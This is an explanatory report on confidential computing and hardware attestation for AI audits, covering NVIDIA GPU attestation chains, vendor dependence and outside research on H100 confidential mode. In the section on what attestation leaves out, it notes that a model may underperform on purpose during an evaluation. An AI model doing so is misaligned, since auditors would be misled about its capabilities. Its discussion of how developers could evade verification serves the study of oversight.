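# Hardware-based verification for AI: vendor dependence, performance overhead and trust in chip makers

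## What a chip can prove about an AI workload

Hardware-based verification uses security features inside processors to give an outsider evidence of what a computer ran. These features are part of confidential computing, which lets people process sensitive data on machines that someone else controls. Some AI companies now use them to hide users' questions from their own staff, and researchers have proposed that auditors, regulators and treaty bodies could use them to check AI developers.

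An auditor might want to confirm that a developer ran an agreed safety test on a particular model, which the developer trained and runs in its own data centre. The developer would not show the auditor the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to copy the model. The auditor might also want to hide the test questions, since the developer could train the model to answer them correctly. On ordinary servers, the auditor would have to rely on the developer's report and logs, which the developer's engineers could falsify.

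### The parts of the arrangement

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor or GPU that the hardware isolates so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter what runs there. In an audit, the operator is the developer, who runs the machine and has physical access to it. An operator normally controls the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, and can use it to read everything in memory. A TEE prevents this because the processor encrypts the memory and never gives the hypervisor the key.

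Early TEEs held a single program and had little memory, which made them a poor fit for AI. Current ones can hold a whole virtual machine, which is then called a confidential virtual machine. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The test program, the questions and the operating system beneath them would all sit inside it. But large models run on GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. The *Confidential Computing Primer* from Cohere, an AI company that sells a protected service of this kind, points out that prompts, weights and intermediate results all pass through GPU memory, so protecting the processor alone is not enough. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs therefore have a confidential mode that brings the GPU into the virtual machine's protected area.

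None of this helps an auditor who cannot tell whether the developer switched the protection on. To check, the auditor needs an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the device and the software it has loaded. As the machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of each piece of software (a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes at all) and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. The auditor, acting as the verifier, decides whether to believe the attestation by checking the signature and comparing the hashes with reference values, the published hashes of approved firmware and software.

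The signature can be trusted only because of the root of trust, the key and code that the manufacturer fixed in the chip and on which every later check depends. Someone who obtained that key could sign an attestation for a machine with no protection. The root of trust is part of the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly and honestly for the guarantee to hold. For the auditor, that base includes the processor, the GPU, the firmware of both, the operating system inside the confidential virtual machine, the test program, and the people who publish the reference values.

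The last term is the threat model, which lists the attackers and attacks that a maker designed its product to withstand and those it excluded. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* covers an administrator who tries to read a protected machine's memory and an attacker who copies weights from a disk. It excludes flaws in the software inside the confidential virtual machine, a compromised administrator of the attestation or key service, side channels (clues such as timing or power use) and physical attack. The last exclusion matters a good deal to the auditor because the developer keeps the machine in its own building.

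### Confidentiality, integrity and attestation

The hardware offers three guarantees, which the parties to an audit need to different degrees. Confidentiality means that nobody outside the trusted execution environment (TEE) can read the data or code inside it, which protects the developer's weights and the auditor's questions. Integrity means that nobody outside the TEE can change the data or code, so an engineer can't swap in a safer model or edit the score partway through. Attestation gives a remote party evidence that the other two guarantees hold. One guarantee can fail without the others. For example, an attacker who could read protected memory but not change it could steal the weights without affecting the score, unless the memory also held keys for forging evidence.

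The list does not include availability. According to NVIDIA's document, the operator can still power the machine off, block the network or refuse to start the job. A developer could therefore cut the connection before a bad score reached the auditor, who would learn only that no score had arrived.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a small working version of the audit. The TEE starts from a published software image, generates a fresh pair of keys and attests to both. The model's owner and the auditor each check that attestation. The owner then sends the weights, and the auditor sends the test code and questions, all encrypted so that only this TEE can decrypt them. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps faulty or malicious code from reaching the rest of the system, and releases a single aggregate score. A final attestation ties the score to the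 hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and goes into a public log.

The team tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that they compressed to fit, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The protected machine produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second. The same number of processor cores without protection produced 2.04, and an unprotected GPU running the uncompressed model produced 202. Protection reduced the speed by about a tenth, and the lack of a GPU accounts for nearly all the rest of the gap. The experiment is good evidence that the steps work together, but weak evidence about the largest models, which need many GPUs. It ran on Nitro Enclaves, a TEE from Amazon's cloud business AWS. AWS designed the hardware and runs the machines, so the auditor and the model's owner had to trust one company for both.

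### What an attestation leaves out

An attestation identifies the software that a machine loaded but does not show whether that software has bugs. If a flaw in the auditor's test program let a specially built model file take control of it, the program's fingerprints would still match the reference values. The fingerprints of a program designed to log confidential prompts would also match.

A matching fingerprint also proves little unless someone has read the source code and can confirm that it compiles to exactly that program. This check relies on a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source gets the same file, bit for bit. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay from late 2025, describes a review of Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp by the security firm Trail of Bits. The firm rated the lack of reproducible builds a high-severity problem because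 one altered instruction could be enough to plant a backdoor, and outside reviewers would have no feasible way to detect it. Meta has since made partial progress, according to the essay.

In the protected run by Schnabl and colleagues, Llama gave toxic output in 2.4% of cases on a benchmark of toxic conversations. The attestation would have been just as valid if the rate had been 40%. Someone still has to decide what rate is acceptable and whether the questions cover the dangers that matter. Their paper also mentions that a model may underperform on purpose during an evaluation, in which case the hardware would still sign the misleading score.

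A signed record from one machine also does not rule out a different run on another. The developer could test one model and release a second, or do the worrying work in a data centre that the auditor does not know about. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, warn of this kind of selective reporting, and add that a developer could spread a job over several sites or cloud companies so that no verifier sees its full size. The design in *Attestable Audits* addresses part of the problem by running the released model in a TEE as well. Each reply comes with an attestation that links it to the audited model and its score, so a user can detect a swap. Machines that never issue an attestation remain hidden, so an auditor would have to find them by other means, such as site inspections or electricity records.

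### Three uses and the party under suspicion

How much these gaps matter depends on who might cheat. The same hardware serves three different purposes, and in each the suspected party usually has physical possession of the machine.

A customer who hides data from the cloud company that holds the machine suspects that company, its staff, or an intruder with their privileges. Cohere's *Security Model* lists several parties that could read a customer's prompts in an ordinary hosted service: the computer supplier, the software layer that serves the model, the model supplier, and Cohere itself as operator of the service. These companies have commercial reasons to keep their word, so the hardware mainly has to stop a rogue employee or a hacker. The hardware also limits what a court can obtain, since a company cannot hand over conversations it cannot read.

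A developer that runs its model on rented machines has to protect the weights from the operator, who could otherwise copy them. In the procedure NVIDIA describes, the developer ships encrypted weights and writes a policy listing the approved software. A key service releases the decryption key only to a confidential virtual machine whose attestation matches the policy. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* gives model weight security as one of two main reasons to adopt such tools. The need grows as AI chips spread beyond their designers' sites. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported in November 2026 that select customers will be able to install TPU 8tx, Google's new system for confidential AI, in their own data centres. A developer whose model ran there would depend on attestation to know what the customer's machines were doing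 with it.

An outside body that checks a developer suspects the developer itself. The developer may own the data centre, as in the auditor's case, or rent it from a cloud company that wants to keep a large customer. It has also built the model and probably much of the code around it. This makes the auditor's problem harder than that of a bank renting a confidential virtual machine. The bank chooses the software inside and needs protection only from people outside, whereas the auditor has reason to doubt both what is inside the TEE and the people who run the building. If the outside body enforces a treaty, the suspect may even be a government, with a government's money and laboratories. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways of governing AI models in use, including attested TEEs, against different kinds of adversary, and found none adequate against a company or agency that serves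 a model with a state's resources behind it.

### Services and proposals in 2026

Several large consumer services already run on such hardware. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, on its own chips in its own data centres, to handle requests too demanding for a phone. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the service would also run on Google's cloud. Google's side uses Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode, and Google's Titan security chip, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026). InfoQ (2026) described the rollout as a preview through the summer, with Apple's own servers running in parallel.

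Google announced a separate service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. According to Google's *Private AI Compute*, the service runs the company's Gemini models on TPUs, AI chips that Google designed. Google claims that the TPU platform has properties "comparable to a typical TEE", without quite calling it one, and says that it allows no administrative access to the workloads. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, reported in September that the company intends to add storage that persists across a person's devices, which would give the service more to protect. Meta has offered Private Processing in WhatsApp since 2025, and Cohere sells businesses a product called Model Vault Encrypted.

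Apple both designs the chips and runs the machines in its original service, as Google does in the TPU part of its own. Someone who distrusts the operator gains less from the hardware in these cases, because the operator also controls the root of trust.

The APIs through which businesses buy access to the leading models are further behind. Ansari's September 2026 paper, using vendors' documents from May, found that none of the four services it examined (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock) offered users attested inference. Google and Amazon rent out the underlying hardware, and Ansari attributes the gap to product decisions because the technology already exists.

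Most checks on developers are still proposals. Researchers want developers to be able to prove that they ran a given safety evaluation, kept a prohibited dataset out of training, or kept a training run below a limit on total computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classed this use of TEEs on AI chips as "requires R&D", two steps below mechanisms that a regulator could deploy today. The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues ran on ordinary processors, so it does not contradict that rating.

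Adopting the hardware for any purpose has four drawbacks. Adopters depend on a few vendors, because only a handful of companies make suitable chips. The protection also slows workloads, by an amount that varies widely from one workload to another. The tools are immature, and Schnabl and colleagues found limited documentation and a lack of easy-to-use software libraries on many platforms. Finally, users who no longer have to trust the cloud company must instead trust that Intel, AMD, NVIDIA, Apple or Google built the chip correctly.

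## How an attestation is built and who stands behind it

A manufacturer's part in an attestation starts in the factory and lasts as long as anyone relies on the chip. Suppose the developer in the audit example runs its model on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU from the Hopper generation, NVIDIA's first with a confidential mode. Before the auditor can accept a score from that machine, software must check a series of signatures and hashes that leads back to NVIDIA. A separate series covers the CPU and leads back to Intel or AMD.

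NVIDIA has published only part of the design. Much of what outsiders know about the rest comes from *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), in which a team at IBM Research and Ohio State University pieced it together from patents, conference talks, an open-source driver and their own experiments.

### The device key and its certificates

During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a secret device key, unique to each GPU, into one-time fuses on the chip. Nobody can change the key later. Anyone with the matching public key can check that a signature came from that GPU but cannot produce such a signature.

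A public key alone does not show who made the chip, because a forger can generate a pair of keys in a moment. NVIDIA therefore issues a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU. The provisioning authority that issues it is certified by the authority for that GPU model, which is certified by NVIDIA's root authority. No other authority certifies the root, so the auditor has to accept its certificate without further proof. The GPU creates a fifth certificate at start-up, which completes the chain.

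The GPU supplies two of the five certificates. The driver, the program through which an operating system controls the GPU, supplies the other three. A tampered driver could supply a false root certificate that makes a false chain appear valid, so the checking software discards the root certificate it receives and uses a copy it already holds.

All of this depends on the people who load keys at the factory and those who guard NVIDIA's signing keys. An attacker with a leaked device key could write a program that passes for a genuine GPU and receives the developer's weights and the auditor's questions. A leaked key from an issuing authority would be worse, since its holder could certify any number of fake GPUs. NVIDIA's documentation for its switch trays, which are networking equipment, describes a separate issuing authority at each manufacturing site. If the company treats GPUs the same way,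 it has more keys to guard, but it could revoke one site's authority without disturbing the others. Customers cannot appoint their own authority, at least on the networking products. For the external security chips in those products, NVIDIA (2026) supports only certificates that lead back to its own root.

### Starting the security processors

The H100 has several small processors for management and security, each running firmware, the low-level software that controls a device. When the GPU powers on, they start one after another, and each checks NVIDIA's signature on the next one's firmware before starting it. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) comes first and starts the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU's resources. The GSP then starts SEC2, a processor designed for confidential mode.

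Gu and colleagues took this order from an answer on NVIDIA's developer forum. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* likewise describes the FSP as the hardware root of trust. On some boards, a separate chip from the company Microchip also checks the FSP's firmware, so the auditor relies on one more supplier. Gu and colleagues could not observe SEC2 starting inside the GPU, so they could only presume that its firmware also needs an NVIDIA signature.

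The signature checks stop the developer from installing altered firmware on its own GPUs, but they do not show that the firmware is secure. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, and so would a version with a backdoor if NVIDIA signed it. The auditor is therefore relying on the engineers who write the firmware and the staff who approve it for signing. A serious enough mistake by either group could let an attacker take over the processor that produces the attestation, and its reports could then no longer be trusted.

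As the GPU starts, it also measures certain security fuses that NVIDIA set at the factory and uses the results to derive a new key pair, the attestation key. The device key signs a certificate for the new public key, which is the fifth in the chain, and the new private key signs the reports. Gu and colleagues could not establish which processor produces those reports. NVIDIA's patents describe SEC2 doing it, but an NVIDIA presentation suggests that the FSP does. They point out that this makes no difference to users, who have to trust both. Someone looking for flaws, however, would need to know which processor's firmware to examine.

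### Agreeing on session keys

The processor and the GPU exchange data over PCIe, a connection the operator can tap. The driver, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine, therefore sets up encryption with the GSP. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), describes a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each side sends the other a number and both calculate the same secret. An eavesdropper who saw both numbers could not calculate that secret.

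The driver and the GPU derive 44 session keys from the secret, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), the slides for a conference talk on the same research. Six keys protect traffic with the GSP and six protect traffic with SEC2. The other 32 belong to eight copy engines, the circuits that move data in bulk. Each engine has separate keys for the two directions of travel, and separate sets for the operating system's kernel and for ordinary programs. Both ends also count the messages, so the receiver rejects an old message that an attacker has recorded and sent again.

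The keys protect the data only if NVIDIA programmed both ends correctly. If either end produced predictable numbers, for example, the operator could work out the secret and read the weights and prompts in transit. NVIDIA has published the source code for the part of the driver that negotiates the keys, so outsiders can inspect that end, but the GSP's firmware is closed-source.

### Checking the report

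Once the connection is in place, the checking software requests the GPU's report. Each of the report's 64 records contains the hash of one piece of firmware or configuration. Another block gives the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. The software verifies the signature, then downloads the reference values for those versions from NVIDIA, in files that NVIDIA has signed. It compares each hash with its reference value, and any mismatch means the GPU is not in an approved state.

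The report also covers the GPU's security settings, which a verifier needs to check as carefully as the versions. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a developer mode that encrypts data as full confidential mode does but leaves the GPU's performance counters open. NVIDIA blocks the counters in full confidential mode because an observer could use them to infer what a program is doing. A verifier that checked only for genuine hardware and current firmware could miss the difference between the two modes.

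A mismatch can occur without tampering. In an advisory, NVIDIA warned that Hopper GPUs could fail attestation after a repair that permanently switches off faulty memory channels. The repair changes the hardware's measurements, and drivers older than version r550.127.05 did not accept the new ones. A developer whose machine failed the check could therefore plausibly blame a repair, and the auditor would need NVIDIA's help to verify that explanation.

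The software also asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the possible answers as good, revoked or unknown. It also includes the reason for a revocation and a check that the answer is fresh, since an attacker could otherwise replay an answer from before the revocation.

NVIDIA runs the revocation service, the service that supplies reference values, and a remote service that can carry out the whole check for a customer. Customers therefore also depend on the company to keep these services available. Its staff must publish correct reference values and revoke certificates promptly, because a wrong value could let firmware with a dangerous flaw pass the check, and a late revocation would leave a stolen key in use. NVIDIA describes attestation as "independent confirmation" that a system is authentic. It is independent of the operator, but NVIDIA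 or its factories supply all the evidence about the GPU.

If every check succeeds, the user can have the software in the virtual machine mark the GPU as ready. The GPU does not accept programs until then.

### The processor's own attestation

NVIDIA's confidential mode needs a processor that can create a confidential virtual machine. The white paper requires Intel TDX or AMD SEV, and recommends AMD's newer SEV-SNP because it also protects memory against alteration. The processor signs its own report on the software the virtual machine loaded at startup. This procedure is similar for Intel and AMD, according to *EnclaveX* (2026), which presents a system for confidential AI across processors and GPUs.

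The GPU's report is of little use without the processor's. The driver keeps the session keys in the virtual machine's memory, so if that memory were unprotected, the developer's engineers could copy the keys and decrypt everything that passed to the GPU. They could also change the checking software so that it accepted a failed report or marked the GPU as ready without checking it. The GPU's reports would still be genuine. The auditor should therefore start with the processor's report, which shows that the virtual machine is protected and identifies the checking software inside it, before relying on that software's result for the GPU.

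*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the same pairing on Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, with one report from Intel TDX and another from the GPU. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks both reports together, for the H100 and the Blackwell B200. This is more convenient, but an auditor who uses it still depends on both manufacturers, and on Intel to read NVIDIA's report correctly.

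The two manufacturers' reports cover different parts of the machine, so neither can make up for a fault in the other, and an attacker needs to forge only one. Someone who could forge the processor's report could present an unprotected machine as a protected one and read everything in it, including the keys for the GPU. Someone who could forge the GPU's report could set up an impostor to receive data that the processor had protected until then. Even when both reports are genuine, the auditor's network connection may lead to a different machine from the one that produced them.

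### Who is still in the trusted computing base

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that a machine's owner starts by trusting that the hardware vendors "did the right thing", and present attestation as the way to confirm this. But an attestation cannot confirm that NVIDIA designed the chip well or approved the right firmware, because the evidence depends on NVIDIA's own signature.

The table compares an ordinary server with one in confidential mode, as seen by an auditor or customer who does not run the machine.

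| Change | Party | What the auditor relies on this party for | What a failure or dishonest act could allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops out | The operator's administrators and remote technicians | Keeping the machine running, but no longer secrecy or honest results | They could stop the job or withhold the score |
| Drops out | Host operating system and hypervisor | Starting the virtual machine, but no longer isolating it | The job might not run |
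| Stays | Authors of the software inside the virtual machine | Handling data correctly | A bug or backdoor could leak weights or change the score |
| Stays | NVIDIA, as designer of the GPU, firmware and drivers | Isolation and encryption that work | An attacker could read or alter data on the GPU |
| Stays | Intel or AMD, as designer of the processor | Isolation and encryption that work | An attacker could read the virtual machine's memory, including the GPU's session keys |
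| Added | NVIDIA's factories and certificate authorities | Unique device keys and well-guarded signing keys | An impostor could pass for a genuine GPU |
| Added | NVIDIA's reference-value and revocation services | Correct values and prompt revocation | Flawed firmware or a stolen key could pass the check |
| Added | Intel or AMD, as certifier of its own processors | Well-guarded keys and correct reports | An unprotected machine could pass for a confidential one |
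| Added | Microchip, on boards that carry its security chip | A second check on the first firmware to start | The GPU would have only its own check on that firmware |
| Added | Authors of the checking software, or whoever runs it as a service | An honest verdict | A failed attestation could appear as a pass |

Anyone who uses an ordinary server already relies on the engineering of NVIDIA and of Intel or AMD. In confidential mode, these companies also certify their own products and become the main defence against the server's operator, so a flaw that would otherwise affect only reliability might expose a model's weights.

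Confidential mode reduces the need to trust the operator's staff but does not remove it. Server technicians normally use a small management processor that gives them access to almost everything in the machine. In confidential mode, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA's GPUs report only the card's general health to that processor, and a debugging port on the GPU stops working. The white paper also claims protection against basic physical attacks, such as a probe on the PCIe connection, but not against sophisticated ones.

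### What outside researchers found in the H100

Gu and colleagues set out to test how far the hardware matches the description of these protections in NVIDIA's white paper. Only one component, the kernel part of the driver, had public source code. The team modified this code to log the traffic between the driver and the GPU, and interpreted the log using the codes of 1,588 commands from NVIDIA's developer kit. They also substituted their own version of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, to see which keys NVIDIA's closed software was using. They compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. Where they could not run a test, they offered a guess labelled as speculation.

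Researchers examined the GPU's control registers, the storage locations a host computer uses to configure and monitor the device. On an ordinary server, administrators can read and change these freely. The researchers' program read the whole 16-megabyte range of register addresses on two H100s, in about 4.2 million four-byte reads per GPU. On the H100 in normal mode, 7.94% of reads returned a value and 80.25% returned an error. On the one in confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero and only 1,042 fields, or 0.02%, returned a value.

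The result supports NVIDIA's claim that confidential mode hides most of the registers. The 1,042 exceptions may be harmless, since a host needs some access to manage the GPU. The team traced one exposed value to the handling of memory errors and rated the risk as low. But they found no public documentation of what each register does, and asked NVIDIA to explain why these remain readable. The program only read the registers, so the scan does not show which ones a host could change.

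The team also examined six paths that carry data and commands between the confidential virtual machine and the GPU. On five, they found that encryption or signatures protected the main content but left some of the surrounding information exposed.

| Path | What it carries | Findings of Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Management commands and replies | Encrypted content, but readable headers and queue positions |
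| Memory transfers with the GSP | Blocks of 8 to 4,096 bytes | Encrypted content, but timing that gives away the largest blocks |
| GPU memory faults | Reports of memory errors | Encrypted content, with one visible pointer of low risk |
| Unified virtual memory | Instructions for moving data between processor and GPU memory | Mostly encrypted, but with readable set-up instructions and some unprotected queue data |
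| Memory scrubbing | Commands to erase old data | Signed but readable commands, and unprotected completion signals |
| CUDA | Users' programs, model weights, prompts and results | No firm finding, because the software is closed |

An operator could use the exposed information to guess what kind of command the driver had sent. The operator might also make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder some commands by altering the unprotected parts. The timing result comes from 4,394 transfers. Those of up to 256 bytes all took roughly the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, which reveals something about the amount of data but not its contents. None of the findings exposed a model's weights or a user's prompts, and none produced a false attestation. Gu and colleagues conclude in their slides that the design secures bulk data, "but not always the context around it".

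How serious this is remains debatable, and the team has changed its own view. The first version of their paper treated interference with the queue that sets up virtual memory as a way to disrupt service, which NVIDIA's threat model excludes. A later version describes it as a partial threat to the integrity of the computation. That is more worrying for an auditor, because a test in which the GPU skipped a command might finish with a wrong score instead of failing to produce one. The researchers did not demonstrate such an attack.

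The gap in the last row of the table matters most to users. CUDA is NVIDIA's software for running general programs on its GPUs, and the CUDA path carries the weights, prompts and answers. Gu and colleagues saw the CUDA driver fetch session keys for the copy engines and for SEC2, which suggests that it encrypts data much as the other paths do. They could not follow the steps that launch a program on the GPU, because those steps stay inside the closed driver. They listed what NVIDIA should protect there, including the program's code, inputs and launch settings, and suggested how it might do so. The study therefore neither confirms nor contradicts NVIDIA's claims about the CUDA path.

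NVIDIA's published description is broader than the evidence from the other paths supports. According to the white paper, any request or response that enters or leaves the GPU "must be encrypted", and the staging buffer, the unprotected memory through which data passes between processor and GPU, holds only encrypted data. This conflicts with the readable headers and with commands that are signed but not encrypted, so the description is accurate for most of the content but not for everything that passes between processor and GPU.

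Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team. Neither the paper nor the slides include a reply, so it is unclear whether NVIDIA considers the exposed information a fault to fix or acceptable under its threat model. NVIDIA has made at least one relevant change, in that earlier drivers used the same key for memory scrubbing as for other commands, and newer ones have separate keys for scrubbing. The paper does not link this change to any outside report.

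In *About CE and SEC2*, a thread on NVIDIA's public developer forum, a user asked how the copy engines and SEC2 work together in confidential mode. NVIDIA replied that these are internal names for parts of the chip that it does not document further. It referred the user to the white paper and deployment guide, and offered to try to add specific details on request.

### Whether closed firmware helps or harms

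Gu and colleagues argue that the closed design makes it hard for anyone outside NVIDIA to judge whether confidential mode meets its own security requirements. Their study supports this, since an experienced team could not find out what 1,042 register fields do, why SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it, or how CUDA launches a program. An auditor with less time and expertise would get no further. Because the firmware is closed, outsiders also cannot use reproducible builds to check it, so a matching reference value for GPU firmware shows only that NVIDIA released it.

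On the other hand, a single vendor that controls the firmware can repair faults across all its devices. NVIDIA has authenticated its GPUs' start-up firmware since the Volta generation. It added encrypted firmware and a way to revoke old versions in the Turing and Ampere generations, and measured start-up in Hopper. Part of the GSP's firmware arrives with the driver, so NVIDIA can replace that part through a software update. After a repair, verifiers can refuse any GPU that still runs the old version, which gives operators a strong reason to install the new one.

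NVIDIA also has an offensive security team that looks for flaws in its products. The company's page crediting those who report flaws lists 14 entries from this team in a single batch from late 2025, alongside reports from universities, security companies and independent researchers. The page is good evidence that NVIDIA has a working process for handling reports, but it covers the company's products in general and doesn't show how closely anyone has examined confidential mode.

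These benefits come from signed firmware and a competent security team, and neither requires secrecy. NVIDIA could publish the source code and still be the only party able to sign a release. Secrecy delays attackers, who have to work out the design before they can look for weaknesses in it. That delay helps somewhat against a rogue employee or an ordinary criminal. It helps less against a government or a large AI developer, because an academic team mapped much of the design using public documents, an open driver and H100s, which a large AI developer has in large numbers.

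A bank that rents a confidential virtual machine can reasonably accept closed firmware, since NVIDIA has a strong commercial reason to keep the cloud company's staff out. An auditor has less reason to trust NVIDIA, because the developer under audit may be one of its largest customers. A treaty body would probably need more than NVIDIA's signature, since some of its member governments may not trust an American manufacturer at all. To satisfy those governments, NVIDIA would have to let inspectors they trust read the firmware and confirm that the same code runs on the chips.

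## Dependence on particular vendors

An auditor who accepts signatures from NVIDIA and Intel also depends on their decisions about which products work together, which online services stay available and how long each chip receives support. Choosing another supplier would avoid some of this dependence, but there are few others. The table shows the main products at the end of 2026.

| Product | What it isolates | Who signs the attestation | Where customers can use it |
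|---|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | Intel | Clouds including Microsoft, Google, IBM and Alibaba |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | AMD | Clouds including Microsoft, Google and Amazon |
| Arm CCA | A whole virtual machine | The company that makes the chip from Arm's design | Depends on the chip maker |
| NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell | A GPU, joined to a confidential virtual machine | NVIDIA for the GPU, and the processor's maker for the rest | Clouds including Microsoft and Google, or the customer's own servers |
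| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A virtual machine with no GPU | Amazon | Amazon's cloud only |
| Google TPU | AI workloads on Google's own chips | Google | Google's Private AI Compute, with TPU 8tx planned for select customers' data centres |
| Apple's server chips | Requests sent to Private Cloud Compute | Apple | Apple's own service, not for rent |

The TDX row lists the cloud providers that SecurityWeek named when Intel launched its fourth-generation Xeon server processors. Amazon, Google and Apple sign attestations for hardware that they usually also operate. Arm licenses its design to other companies, including cloud companies, so the same overlap could arise with Arm-based hardware. An auditor who wants different companies to sign and operate the hardware is mostly limited to Intel or AMD for the processor and NVIDIA for the GPU.

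*EnclaveX* gives NVIDIA's GPUs and the processors of the British company Graphcore as examples of AI chips with a TEE. It does not mention the AI chips made by AMD (Instinct), Amazon (Trainium) or Huawei (Ascend), but its list is only illustrative, so the omission is weak evidence that they lack a TEE. Still, NVIDIA is the only maker in the table whose protected AI chips several cloud companies rent out. Its next generation, Rubin, also has this protection. In May, Red Hat (2026) described Rubin support as still to come, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Rubin with Hopper and Blackwell.

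### Approved pairings

A developer cannot assemble a protected machine from any parts that happen to have the right features. In May 2026, NVIDIA made the first general release of a reference design based on Confidential Containers, an open-source project for running packaged applications inside confidential virtual machines. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* specifies the hardware and software for that design:

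| Part | Approved choices |
|---|---|
| GPU | H100, H200, B200 or RTX Pro 6000 Server Edition |
| Processor | AMD Milan or Genoa, or Intel Emerald Rapids or Granite Rapids |
| Host operating system | Ubuntu 25.10, with Linux kernel 6.17 or later |
| Program that runs the virtual machine | QEMU 10.1 with extra patches |
| Kernel inside the virtual machine | Linux 6.18.5 |

The list includes no Arm processors. Owners of Intel servers had to wait for support because NVIDIA's *Early Access* version worked only with AMD's SEV-SNP. Customers who use Red Hat's OpenShift to manage their machines can try the GPU features only as a technology preview.

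A GPU's generation is also not enough to tell whether it supports confidential computing. NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, contains a Blackwell GPU but has no confidential mode, according to a reply in *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a thread on the company's developer forum. The reply describes this as a limitation of the Spark's chip, not of all products that combine an Arm processor with a Blackwell GPU. NVIDIA counts the larger B300 among the Blackwell GPUs that have a hardware root of trust, but the May container release did not include it.

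Another NVIDIA document, *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements*, gives a Dell server with two AMD EPYC 9555 processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs as an example of a validated machine. It adds that other platforms need their own validation. The EPYC 9555 is from a newer generation than the AMD processors on the container list, so a buyer has to check which document applies to the software they plan to run.

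Owners also depend on NVIDIA for firmware. Protecting a single Hopper GPU with NVIDIA's 580 series of drivers requires firmware version 1.8.0 on an H100 or H200, and version 2.5.0 or later of the program that checks the GPU's report. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that going back from 1.8.0 to an earlier version is unsupported. Old firmware may contain known flaws, but an owner who upgrades and then finds a new fault may have to wait for NVIDIA to fix it. For example, version 1.6.0 could make a GPU disappear from a multi-GPU Hopper system during start-up, and the same page advises owners of those systems to avoid it.

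In the container design, the operator must also put every GPU on a server into confidential mode. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* rule out protecting only some of them. A developer with an eight-GPU server could not, for example, set aside two GPUs for an audit and leave the other six in ordinary use.

Because of these lists, a rule requiring attestation would, in practice, also dictate what developers buy. Some of a developer's existing machines would probably not be on the lists, and the developer could truthfully say that it had no approved way to attest them.

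### Certificates and online services

A buyer with an approved machine still depends on the manufacturers each time someone checks it, because the verifier needs their certificates, reference values and revocation lists. The manufacturers set the terms for supplying these.

Until 15 August 2025, anyone could use NVIDIA's attestation services without an account. NVIDIA then began to require an API key, a code that identifies the customer. It planned to slow down requests without a key, and to offer free access for research and paid commercial licences. These terms are not unreasonable for a company that runs the service at its own cost, but they mean that an auditor needs an account with the company whose chips the audit relies on.

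Users also depend on the vendor to renew certificates before they expire. Jun Kimura, of the Japanese company Datachain, noticed that an Intel certificate used to sign information about approved processor versions would expire on 21 May 2025. Datachain's system rejected anything out of date, so Kimura asked on Intel's forum whether a replacement would arrive in time. An Intel moderator replied that Intel had issued one that day. If Intel had been late, Datachain would have had to choose between rejecting genuine machines and relaxing its rules.

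Intel's current attestation method, Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), gives customers more control than its older one did. DCAP has open-source software that lets a customer run its own attestation service. An auditor could store Intel's certificates locally and check reports without sending each one to Intel. Intel still issues and revokes the certificates.

### Intel's withdrawal of SGX

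Intel has already withdrawn a widely used TEE from one group of customers. Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which isolates a single program instead of a whole virtual machine, first appeared in Intel's consumer processors in 2015. Film studios' copy protection came to depend on it, so a PC could play 4K Ultra HD Blu-ray discs only if its processor had SGX.

Intel then dropped the feature from its 11th-generation and later Core processors. gHacks' *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* (January 2022) reported that owners of newer machines could not play the discs. CyberLink, the maker of the playback program PowerDVD, concluded that it could no longer support the discs on newer processors. It advised customers to keep their 7th- to 10th-generation machines and to check that any system or driver update still supported SGX before installing it. Intel confirmed that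 the discs would not play on the newer chips and offered no workaround.

Consumers had very little warning. Hackaday's *SGX Deprecation Prevents PC Playback Of 4K Blu-ray Discs* found the change in a table on page 51 of a 184-page data sheet for the 12th-generation chips. A buyer who did not read data sheets might have learned of it only when a disc failed to play.

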